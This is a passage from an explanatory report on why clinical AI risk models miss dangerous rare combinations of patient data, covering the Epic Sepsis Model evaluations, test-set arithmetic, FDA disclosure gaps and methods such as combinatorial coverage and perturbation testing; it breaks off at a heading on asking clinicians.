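In the pneumonia data, care changed the outcome. Care can also be a model input, because records contain the tests and treatments that clinicians ordered. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes many models look more useful than they are. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test, a blood test that helps show its severity, the order may enter the record before the result. A model that raises the estimated risk after the order may predict well, but its estimate partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. It may be much less accurate when nobody suspects sepsis, which is when a warning would help most.

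Yang and colleagues distinguish this from leakage, in which a model receives information that did not exist when it made its prediction, such as a diagnosis code that staff enter at discharge. Developers can detect leakage by checking timestamps, but a lactate order passes that check because it was already in the record at that time. The usual fitting procedure does not distinguish between signs of illness and signs of a clinician's concern, since either can reduce the average loss.

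The strongest evidence that clinicians' actions carry this much information comes from Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data and records of what clinicians had initiated, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. One version used only demographic data, another added what was known at admission, and the fullest also included charges from the first day, which can show that someone ordered a test but not what the result was.

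The fullest version had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. These figures were close to published results for models that used the whole electronic record, so a model could reach similar average performance without any measurements from the patient's body. This does not prove that the whole-record models rely on clinicians' actions, because a charge for a ventilator also reveals a lot about how ill the patient is.

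Shortcuts of this kind become more dangerous when a patient's findings mislead the staff. The invented 24-year-old who is bleeding while on a beta-blocker has a normal pulse, which may reassure the doctor, who then orders no lactate test. Suppose the hospital's improved model includes the correct interaction and estimates her risk at 45%. If the model also subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds when nobody has ordered a lactate test, because untested patients usually do well, its estimate falls to 15%, below the alert level of 20%. Her normal pulse has then led both the doctor and the model to underestimate her risk, so the model no longer provides an independent check.

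Caruana and colleagues found a similar pattern in the pneumonia data. The estimated risk was lower when the database held no value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. They thought this was because doctors typically did not order the test for patients who looked healthy. But the database used the same code for missing and normal results, so the lower risk may partly reflect normal results.

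### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model has been the main test of this argument. Epic Systems supplied it to hundreds of US hospitals to warn staff about patients who might develop sepsis. The first version was a regression model with fixed weights. According to Yang and colleagues, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for that version.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), an independent evaluation, found much worse performance, with an AUROC of 0.63. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. These percentages imply that only about one in eight hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis.

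Those figures do not show how much the model depended on clinicians' actions, but a 2024 evaluation by Kamran and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, addressed this more directly. The AUROC was 0.62 when the evaluation included all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, about the same as chance, when the evaluation excluded predictions made once there was evidence that staff were planning treatment. Staff seem to have learned little from the model that they did not already suspect. However, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a wide range of AUROCs, from 0.47 to 0.83, for external evaluations of the model's first version.

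Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses boosted trees fitted to local patients. Its inputs include procedures and the medicines that staff have given, so it too could use clinicians' actions as shortcuts.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but performance varied considerably between institutions, and the model raised many alerts for patients who did not have sepsis. The researchers also tested it using only data from before the patient met the sepsis criteria or the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, whichever came first. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between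 0.80 and 0.90.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers must measure each model's early performance directly rather than infer it from the model's overall performance or from an earlier version. The second version kept nearly all its accuracy, which also counts against the stronger claim that sepsis models mostly repeat what doctors already suspect. However, some signs of suspicion could remain in the inputs, because a doctor may be worried before ordering anything and nurses may already be measuring vital signs more often. Excluding later predictions also changes which patients and time periods the test covers, so the small drop in accuracy does not measure exactly how much the model gains from clinicians' actions.

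These figures are averages over large groups of patients. They show how a model can depend on clinicians' actions, but not whether either version fails for a rare combination of findings.

### When the history in the record is wrong

A model can also go wrong because the history it receives differs from the patient's real history. The pneumonia database stored a zero both for a normal finding and for a finding the medical record did not mention. A zero for asthma could therefore mean that the patient did not have asthma or that nobody had written it down, and Cooper and colleagues note that the researchers could not tell which.

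Such an error hardly matters for most patients. Suppose the emergency department's model includes the correct interaction between low blood pressure and a beta-blocker. The table shows the model's estimates for young beta-blocker users with a normal pulse, based on the invented figures used earlier.

| Current blood pressure | Beta-blocker in the record | Beta-blocker missing, stored as "no" |
|---|---|---|
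| Normal | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Low | 45% | 7.6% |

The same missing entry changes the estimate by less than a percentage point when the patient's pressure is normal, but prevents the alert when her pressure is low. The failure therefore involves a rare combination, even though the model has learned that combination correctly. Changing the model's weights can't fix this, because the model never receives the fact that distinguishes her from other patients.

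Missing entries in the training records would also be hard to notice. In the earlier example, patients with low pressure made 20 visits with a recorded beta-blocker and 3,000 without one. If another ten beta-blocker users had no record of the drug, the program would count them among the 3,000. Their high risk would raise that group's average risk only from 7.6% to 7.7%.

A patient who is new to a hospital may have no recorded history. If the software stores every missing diagnosis and medicine as "no", someone with a serious long-term illness looks the same as someone who has always been healthy. The effect may be larger in models that count past visits. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of readmission within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 inputs. Its most predictive inputs included the numbers of visits in the past three, six and twelve months. One patient with 40 past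 hospital visits had an estimated readmission risk of 93%. If a patient like this went to a new hospital that did not receive the old records, every visit count would start again at zero.

Even an accurate visit count can make a risk estimate misleading. In the readmission model, a few recent outpatient visits raised the estimated risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lowered it. Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with that many visits were receiving regular outpatient care, and many of them were on dialysis. Suppose one of these patients misses a week of dialysis and arrives with severe muscle weakness. Their visit count for the past year is still above 100, so it lowers the estimated risk even though the care that kept their risk low has stopped. This error would affect only the small group of patients who have both a high visit count and an unusual current finding.

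Hospitals also record the same history in different ways. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, one hospital may use a less specific diagnosis code, report a test in different units, or query its database slightly differently to decide whether a patient has a condition. They found that equivalent changes in coding hardly affected a model's outputs in their diabetes data, so many such differences are probably harmless. But an average over all patients could still hide a difference that matters only in certain combinations. For example, the training hospitals might identify beta-blocker users from a list of medicines taken at home, while another hospital might use the medicines its own staff have given. At the second hospital, the model would work for a patient who has already received a dose on the ward, but a patient who takes a beta-blocker at home and has just arrived in the emergency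 department would be recorded as taking none.

Differences in recording can put an ordinary value outside the range of a model's training data. The pneumonia data listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had recorded it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital supplied the model with real rates from its monitors, a healthy pulse of 76 would fall in a range with no training data. Caruana and colleagues noticed the gap because the heart-rate curve had a strange shape, and they were unsure what risk a model should predict there.

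### Why more records of the same kind do not help

More data helps when a model has too few examples of a combination. A dataset the size of Comet's would help with the bleeding 24-year-old. But suppose that staff at the training hospitals already knew that a normal pulse can hide bleeding in patients on beta-blockers. They gave these patients blood at once, and only 8% deteriorated. The estimate of that risk would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction with 20 examples, and by about a third of a point with 23,600.

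The larger dataset would therefore give a very precise estimate of 8%, well below the alert level. At a hospital whose staff did not know about the problem, the patient's risk without prompt treatment might still be 45%, but the model would raise no alert. This is the asthma problem in a rare combination, and more records from the same hospitals would only make the 8% estimate more precise.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether more data would have helped the pneumonia project. They trained neural networks on between 100 and 6,000 patients and found little further improvement beyond about 3,000. They concluded that more records with the same inputs from the same patient population were unlikely to improve the predictions. But their test measured deaths among hospital patients, so it could not have detected the danger of sending patients with asthma home, however large the dataset.

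Correcting this kind of error requires different data. For missing history, a hospital would need to obtain the patient's records from elsewhere or store "unknown" separately from "no". For patterns caused by treatment, developers would need to know what happens to similar patients who receive different care. Cooper and colleagues planned to use a study that included pneumonia patients treated at home as well as in hospital. This would help, but doctors choose whom to send home, so the two groups would still differ in ways the records might not show.

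Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would remove that difference, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical because some severely ill patients would have to stay at home. They suggested randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the model and comparing how their patients fared. Such a trial could detect harm to a group as large as the patients with asthma, but it would probably include too few patients with any one rare combination to detect harm to them.

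## Why does testing before release miss these failures?

Before release, developers usually test a finished model on a test set, past records with known outcomes that they did not use to fit the model. They report averages over the patients in this set, such as accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, and sensitivity, the share of affected patients whom it detects. The test set may include nobody with a particular rare combination of data.

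### How many visits a test needs

Suppose a developer tests the invented model for adults under 30, which underestimates the risk for patients with low blood pressure and a normal pulse who take a beta-blocker. These patients make 1 visit in 5,000. If the developer picks 2,000 visits at random, the chance that none of them involves the combination is

(1 − 1/5,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.67

| Visits in the test set | Expected number with the combination | Chance that there are none |
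|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 500 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 15,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 60 | practically zero |

About two times in three, then, a test of 2,000 visits cannot reveal the fault. Even if the test set includes a patient with the combination, the fault may stay hidden, because 55% of these patients do not deteriorate and a low estimate then looks correct. The chance of including at least one who does deteriorate is only about 16%. That patient would also be easy to overlook. If 3% of all patients deteriorate (another invented figure), about 60 in the test set will, and the model will miss some of them for ordinary reasons.

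Showing that the model is safe for these patients takes far more data than seeing one error. If the model fails for a share p of them, the chance that it handles n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To bring the limit down to 5%, the developer needs 60 patients with the combination and no failures among them. At one such patient per 5,000 visits, that takes about 300,000 visits. If "failure" means missing a patient who deteriorates, only patients who deteriorate count, and the developer needs about 670,000 visits.

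Even if the model misjudged every patient with the combination instead of none, its overall accuracy would fall by only 1/5,000, or 0.02 percentage points. In a test of 2,000 visits, chance alone moves an accuracy of 90% by about 1.3 points in either direction. With 300,000 visits, the variation is still about 0.1 points, five times the effect of the fault. A larger test set therefore helps only if someone counts these patients separately. Among the 60 expected in 300,000 visits, about 27 would deteriorate, whereas the model predicts six.

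A model may also have many such faults. Suppose there are 100 dangerous combinations, each found in 1 visit in 5,000, and no patient has more than one. Together they affect 2% of visits, so a test set of 2,000 visits contains about 40 affected ones. But about 67 of the combinations do not occur in the test set, about 27 occur once and about six occur more than once. The developer might notice that accuracy is a little lower than hoped, but the errors would seem unrelated.

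### How a good average hid a fifth of the cases

Averages can also hide problems in groups that are not rare. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed this in 2019 with three sets of X-rays. One set, of hip fractures, came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The other two were public. MURA is a collection of limb X-rays that radiologists labelled normal or abnormal, and CXR14 holds 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients.

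| Task | Measure | All cases | A group with better results | A group with worse results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 99.7% (pertrochanteric fractures, below the neck of the thigh bone) | 91.1% (cervical fractures, through the neck) |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal hardware) | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |
| Collapsed lung | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 (chest drain) | 0.77 (no chest drain) |

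In MURA, the model performed worst on degenerative joint disease, which was more common than fractures or hardware. Only 60% of the X-rays showing the disease were originally labeled abnormal, so the model had learned from many wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this weakness was unlikely to harm patients, because the disease is rarely urgent.

The gap for collapsed lungs, or pneumothorax, was more dangerous. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and found one in 80% of them. When the model flagged an X-ray, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

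The model had probably learned to treat the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. This shortcut works in old records, but a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is usually out of danger. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The overall AUROC of 0.87 mostly measured the model's performance on patients who no longer needed its help.

One in five pneumothorax cases had no drain, so the test set contained plenty of these patients. The problem went unnoticed because the labels did not record drains. Even when developers label a small group, it may have too few cases to measure the miss rate precisely. The hip-fracture model missed about four of 38 subtle fractures, so its true miss rate for such fractures could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%.

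### Why checks by age or sex miss combinations

Many developers now report results separately by age or sex. The invented additive model would pass such checks almost automatically, because its predicted totals match the observed totals in every group defined by a single input, exactly in the training records and closely in new patients from the same population. The developer would see the error only by checking patients who both have low blood pressure and take a beta-blocker.

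In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) showed a related effect by adding two marks to chest X-rays, a set of bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. In the training data, each mark was much more common on X-rays of enlarged hearts, so a model could use both as shortcuts. In the test data, each mark appeared equally often with and without an enlarged heart. The researchers first treated the lines as a known problem and the tag as an unknown one. Comparing X-rays with and without lines revealed a gap in accuracy but missed much larger gaps between the four combinations of lines and tag. None of these combinations was rare, so the check missed the larger gaps only because it considered one of the two marks.

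Bissoto and colleagues then studied unedited images, using 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient information. They used 22,281 of them to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. Its accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex, race and the direction of the X-ray. When a program instead sorted the images into 15 groups by their appearance and the model's output, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% (the abstract gives 90% as the upper end).

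One of the 15 groups suggests how checking one characteristic at a time can miss failures that occur when characteristics combine. The model detected 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 47% in people with a body mass index (BMI) above 40, close to its overall rate of 47%. In this group, which had unusually many men and people with a high BMI, it detected only about 10%. That estimate is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and the group may also share some characteristic that nobody recorded, so this is only a possible example of a harmful combination.

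The widest gaps in this study need some caution because the program used the model's own output to form the groups. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model flagged 98% of the patients with enlarged hearts but also 98% of those without. Sorting images by the model's score will tend to produce groups like this. The 61% group was the only one whose AUROC, which does not depend on where the developer sets the threshold, differed significantly from that of the rest of the data. Even the smallest of the 15 groups held 223 images, or 1% of the test set, so it was 50 times as common as the combination in the invented case.

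Checking one characteristic at a time can also point to the wrong cause. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, criticises most subgroup evaluations for treating race, age and imaging features as independent when they are related. When the study considered them together, architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality, while race and breast density had no significant association with misses. This method separates the effects of related characteristics, but it does not by itself test whether two of them are dangerous only in combination.

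A developer who tested every combination of inputs would get many false alarms. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, there are 760 patient groups defined by the values of two inputs and 9,120 defined by three. Even if the model were perfect and every group had enough patients, about 456 of the three-input groups would look abnormal by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

### Why test data from the same hospitals repeats the gaps

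Developers often make a test set by randomly setting aside some of the records they collected and training on the rest. The two sets are therefore similar, which helps in estimating average performance, but combinations that are rare or missing in one are likely to be rare or missing in the other. If 20 patients in a collection of 100,000 visits have a particular combination, a test set made from a fifth of the visits will contain about four of them. It will contain none if those patients usually go to another hospital and so never appear in the collection.

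Misleading patterns in the training data also appear in the test data. In the pneumonia study, the training and test patients came from the same hospitals, so a model that rated people with asthma as low risk would have scored well. The chest drains had a similar effect, because most patients with a collapsed lung in the test data had one. If a hospital often fails to record beta-blockers, they will often be missing from its test data too.

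Randomly dividing data into training and test sets may not even separate the patients. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* describes a model for rare neurological diseases that made no errors on its internal test set. The researchers had removed exact copies of images but had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring slices from one person's scan could have been in both sets. They advise particular caution about the perfect result. Such overlap could be especially serious for a rare combination, because one patient with several visits may supply most of the examples, and a model that has learned to recognise that patient would seem to handle the combination well.

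Testing at other hospitals avoids some of these shared gaps. The first Epic Sepsis Model, for example, did much worse in an independent evaluation than Epic had reported. But tests at other hospitals can still include too few patients with a rare combination. The independent evaluation covered 38,455 hospitalizations, which would include about eight examples of a combination found in 1 of every 5,000. The four-system evaluation of the second version covered 227,091 stays and would include about 45, fewer than the 60 needed for a 5% limit. Other hospitals may also treat patients the same way. If they all send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, asthma will look protective in their records too.

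### How much device summaries disclose

Hospitals that want to know whether a manufacturer tested a device on patients like theirs can consult the summary that FDA publishes with its decision. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices that FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. The study design was missing from 46.7% of the summaries, the training sample size from 53.3%, the number of study sites from 81.6% and demographic information from 95.5%.

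Among the devices whose summaries did give a sample size, the median was 300 participants, and the middle half had between 135 and 700. Lin and colleagues call this the training sample in their abstract but the sample size in their results, so it is only a rough guide to the size of test sets. If test sets typically had 300 participants, 94% of sets that size would contain nobody with the invented combination. The largest sample, with 374,160 participants, would contain about 75 such patients.

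Only 60 of the 691 summaries (8.7%) reported results for separate groups of patients. Of those, 49 did so by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, five by BMI, one by skin tone and one by diabetes, the only illness included. None of the 60 reported results by medication, so they would not help a doctor who wanted to know how the software performs for patients taking beta-blockers.

Reporting has improved. Of the devices cleared before 2021, 2.5% had such an assessment, compared with 19.3% of those cleared later. Of the summaries for the 168 devices that FDA authorised in 2024, 15.5% reported race or ethnicity and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

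Published studies and foreign regulators provide little of the missing information. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found 545 validation studies of radiology products, of which 83 gave results by age, sex or race. In Japan, none of the 20 radiology products in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* came with such results. Three had reported differences between makes of scanner. One of these, a program for finding lung nodules, detected 65% of nodules on one make and 69% on another.

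Some manufacturers have probably tested patient groups that they never mention in public. Lin and colleagues note that the summaries may leave out data that FDA received, and *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes testing on subsets as an important requirement for FDA approval. Hospitals and outside researchers still cannot check which groups were tested or how many patients each contained.

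### Whether more evidence before clearance would help

Nearly all the devices that Lin and colleagues studied reached the market through FDA's 510(k) process. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not have to run a prospective study, which follows new patients instead of analysing old records. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) suggest that FDA could either require prospective evaluation before clearance or grant temporary clearance that lapses unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data.

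Their main evidence is that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This does not show that more testing would have prevented the recalls, since manufacturers that publish studies may differ in other ways. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later reported a weaker link. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device's risk of recall in its first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. The first Epic Sepsis Model is arguably better evidence for the proposal, because independent testing on ordinary patients revealed a large problem.

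Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and about three-quarters of those trials had fewer than 500 participants. They propose a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards, with planned analyses of subgroups. They write that manufacturers hesitate because trials bring little immediate return, hospitals use different record systems, and the software may be out of date by the time a trial ends.

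Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* describes January 2026 guidance that lets more decision-support software reach the market without FDA review. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) raised the possibility of testing devices in two stages, first with benchmarks and then with clinical confirmation. But the paper covers only generative AI, and FDA is taking comments on it until 19 October 2026.

The table uses the same arithmetic as before to show which failures a trial of 2,000 patients could catch. The last column gives the highest failure rate that would still be possible if the trial found no failures in the group.

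| How common the affected group is | Expected patients in the trial | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 400 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 20 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.4 | up to 100% |

The proposal would therefore work well against failures that affect many patients, if someone analyses the affected group. It could expose a model that performs badly in new hospitals, or one that receives data in a different form from its training records. But a trial of 500 patients would have a 90% chance of including nobody with the 1-in-5,000 combination, and a trial of 2,000 would have a 67% chance, the same as the test set. Reaching 60 such patients would take 150 trials of 2,000. Some combinations would be missing from a trial of any size, because the trial excludes the patients who have them. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded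 pregnant women and that almost all of them excluded children.

Even a large prospective study can miss these failures if clinicians do not see the software's output. Care then stays the same, so a pattern like the asthma rule would still look correct. The study could detect this danger only if clinicians acted on the output, which would require safeguards for the patients.

A time-limited clearance can draw on more patients than a trial before release, because the number grows as hospitals use the software. If the invented model assessed two million visits a year, about 400 would involve the combination, more than enough for a 5% limit. But about 180 of those patients would deteriorate without an alert that year. The manufacturer could also satisfy a request for confirmatory data by reporting excellent overall accuracy, since the fault lowers it by only 0.02 points. To catch the fault, FDA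 would have to ask for results in patients with low blood pressure who take a beta-blocker, or for a search that could find such a group without anyone specifying it in advance.

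## Which tests can find dangerous combinations before release?

Testing software on more ordinary patients is a slow way to find a rare fault, so researchers have developed tests that search directly for cases where it fails. Five kinds of test could help the makers of the invented emergency department model. Most of the evidence for these tests comes from images, synthetic patients and single abnormal findings rather than rare combinations in patient records.

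### Listing the combinations in the data

Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, point out that tests can run all of the code without showing how a model responds to rare inputs. Combination coverage measures the data instead. The developer divides continuous values such as blood pressure into bands, lists every pair or triple of input values that a patient could have, and checks which of them occur in the data. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines the measure as a proportion:

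coverage = combinations that appear in the data / combinations that could occur

Thirty yes-or-no inputs form 435 pairs, and each pair can take four sets of values, which gives 1,740 combinations. The same inputs form 4,060 triples with eight sets of values each, or 32,480 combinations.

A test set can have high coverage and still lack important combinations. If each of the thirty findings were present in 5% of visits, independently of the others (invented figures), a test set of 2,000 visits would contain about 90% of the 32,480 combinations. Most of these are easy to cover because they include at least one absent finding, and absent findings are common. Of the 4,060 combinations in which a patient has all three findings, the test set would lack about 78%. A training set of 100,000 visits would contain nearly all of them, but with an average of only 12 or 13 examples each. A developer therefore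 needs to know the number of examples of each combination as well as the coverage.

A low count marks a combination of inputs as worth testing but doesn't show that the model gets it wrong. In a pilot study with several types of model, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers observed that uneven counts could raise or lower performance, that adding data might not remove the effect, and that methods for ranking inputs by importance did not predict it.

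A hospital could use the same lists to compare its own patients with the training population. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a measure based on the combinations that one dataset contains and another lacks. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021), Lanus, Freeman and colleagues used coverage to help predict how a model trained on one dataset would perform on another.

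When the data lacks a combination, a developer can test the model on an artificial patient who has it. A covering array is a table of test cases in which every combination of a chosen size appears at least once. For example, thirty findings that are each present or absent form 435 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations, for a total of 1,740. Each patient covers 435 of these, and eight patients are enough to cover them all. Patient 1 has none of the findings, which covers every pair with both absent. The developer gives each finding to a different group of four among the other seven patients, which is possible because there are 35 such groups. Two groups of four must overlap when there are only seven patients, so at least one patient has both findings. The groups also differ, so at least one patient has only the first finding of the pair and at least one has only the second.

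Combinations of three findings need more test cases than pairs do, but 78 are enough. If a coin toss decides each finding for 78 artificial patients, the set misses an average of 0.97 of the 32,480 possible combinations. Because that average is below one, there must be at least one set of 78 that includes every combination.

These artificial patients have no known correct answer because, unlike real patients, they have no recorded outcome to check a prediction against. Conventional software often has a specification that gives the right output for each input, but a risk model has only the outcomes of past patients. Clinicians could not easily supply the answers either, because patients 2 to 8 in the small table each have about 17 of the thirty findings, and clinicians almost never meet anyone like that. The array can still reveal crashes and absurd outputs.

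*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes how to avoid this problem by selecting existing labelled images that match each combination. The selected images resembled the training data less as the combinations grew from two characteristics to four. The error rate on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in use, although the set may be good at exposing weaknesses. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) showed with handwritten digits that coverage can help select test sets that are hard for a model.

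The main weakness of combination coverage is that it does not show which rare combinations are dangerous. In the thirty-input example, all 4,060 triples of present findings are about equally rare, and most of them probably involve no interaction.

### Searching for groups with many errors

In subgroup discovery, a program sorts patients into groups that nobody has defined in advance, and the developer looks for groups in which the model makes many errors. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025).

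The researchers first used an external model, trained on ordinary non-medical images, to convert each medical image into a list of numbers describing its content. They added the predicted probabilities from the model under test to each list. A clustering program then sorted the images into 15 groups with similar descriptions and predictions, without using any diagnoses or facts about the patients. Finally, the researchers assigned a separate set of test images to these groups and used the diagnoses for those images to measure the model's accuracy in each group.

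For chest X-rays, the method consistently found groups in which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% in most groups. Among 68,496 test images of skin lesions, it found a group of 738 in which accuracy was only 5%. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so almost all the errors must have been false alarms, with roughly 680 or more benign lesions called malignant. Sorting the images by recorded features such as the colour and area of the lesion did not reveal a gap this large.

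Researchers can't use existing records to confirm that a discovered group is real, because no record names it. In their 2026 follow-up on chest X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues used several checks that need no such labels. They compared each group with all the remaining images, and sensitivity differed significantly in seven of the 15 groups, even at a stricter significance level that allowed for the number of comparisons. They also checked whether any recorded fact, such as a patient's sex or the presence of a medical device, was much more common inside the group than outside it. The planted marks provided another check because the researchers knew the true groups, and the method found them.

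Retraining can also test whether a group captures a real cause of error, because such a group should help to correct it. The researchers noticed many pacemakers in the group with the second-worst accuracy. They retrained the model to reduce its worst group's errors, adding only labels that marked which images belonged to that group. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker images. But only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so this small gain could be due to chance.

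The choice of external model also affects which groups the search finds. Using a model trained on biomedical images produced groups with similar performance gaps but different characteristics. One group, which the original search had not isolated, contained mostly older patients, and the tested model detected only 17% of their enlarged hearts. Other groups did not match any recorded patient information, so a specialist would have to examine the images for a shared feature.

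The bigger problem with rare combinations is how few test images contain them. A combination found in 1 of every 5,000 patients would appear in only four or five of the 22,281 test X-rays, and the program would probably place those images in a much larger group whose average hides the errors. Having the program form more groups might separate them, but four or five images are too few to measure an error rate.

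*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method intended to make discovered groups easier to interpret. The developer chooses named characteristics, such as age band, camera and image quality, and a program estimates the probability of each from the image. CAPRA measures how often these estimates are wrong on a small set of images for which the characteristics are recorded, then corrects the probabilities accordingly. The developer can then estimate the tested model's errors for each age band or camera, even when that information is missing from the records.

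On Brazilian eye photographs, age was the characteristic most closely linked to errors, and CAPRA's groups matched the recorded age groups for 83.3% of images. Groups based on image similarity alone matched for 37.6%. On chest X-rays, a rival method that clusters heat maps of the model's explanations matched the recorded groups more often than CAPRA did, at 84.2% against 70.5%. Li and colleagues also used CAPRA's groups in five retraining methods on three datasets. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but balanced accuracy fell in four.

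CAPRA examines one characteristic at a time because, as Li and colleagues explain, combining characteristics leaves too few examples for stable estimates. A version for patient records would therefore check young patients and beta-blocker users separately, and the invented model would look accurate in both groups.

### Changing the inputs and watching the output

A perturbation test changes a patient's data slightly and checks whether the model's decision changes. In the RISED framework, Bellibatlu and colleagues use changes that leave the patient's condition the same, such as a different unit for a test result. For each kind of change, they calculate

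flip rate = patients whose decision changes / all patients tested

and then average the rates. The limit is 5%. Repeated resampling of the test patients gives a 95% range for the average, and the model passes only if the whole range is below the limit. It fails if the whole range is above, and otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a boosted-tree model on 2,000 synthetic patients, measuring how often its predictions flipped after changes to the patient data. The flip rate ranged from 2.5% for a small change in recorded age to 10.1% for random noise. The average was 6.4% (range 5.8% to 7.0%), so the model failed the test despite an AUROC of 0.96. Logistic regression and a random forest passed on the same patients, with averages of 2.7% and 1.9%. The result depends on which changes the developer chooses. Random noise does not resemble a hospital's recoding,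 and Bellibatlu and colleagues present it only as a baseline.

A model with a low flip rate is stable, but its predictions can still be wrong. If it wrongly ignored a fact about patients, for example, its predictions would never flip when that fact changed. On the diabetes records, the average flip rate was only 0.04%, although the model ranked patients much better in some demographic groups than in others.

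The average flip rate can also hide a dangerous flip. Suppose a recoding error removes beta-blockers from the medication list. Patients with low blood pressure who take these drugs then lose their alert, even if the hypothetical model has learned the correct interaction. They make up 1 in 5,000 visits, so the average flip rate is 0.02%, or 1/250 of the limit. Calculated separately, the rate for this combination would be 100%.

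Developers can also make changes that should matter. To test whether a model lets findings A and B interact, they can enter the same patient four times, with both findings, with each one alone and with neither, and compare the log-odds:

interaction = (both) − (A only) − (B only) + (neither)

A developer can test whether a model treats two inputs as interacting by taking its output when both are present, subtracting its output for each alone, and adding its output for neither. A result of zero means that the model treats them as unrelated. For low blood pressure and a beta-blocker, the original additive model gives −2.2 + 2.5 + 3.7 − 4 = 0, whereas the true relation gives −0.2 + 2.5 + 3.7 − 4 = 2. Testing the model this way requires no data on patient outcomes, and a computer can quickly repeat the calculation for all 435 pairs of thirty inputs. If the model is not additive, the result may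 vary with the patient's other findings, so the developer would have to repeat the test for many different patients. The test produces a list of pairs that the model treats as unrelated, but someone still has to know which of them should interact.

### Asking clinicians

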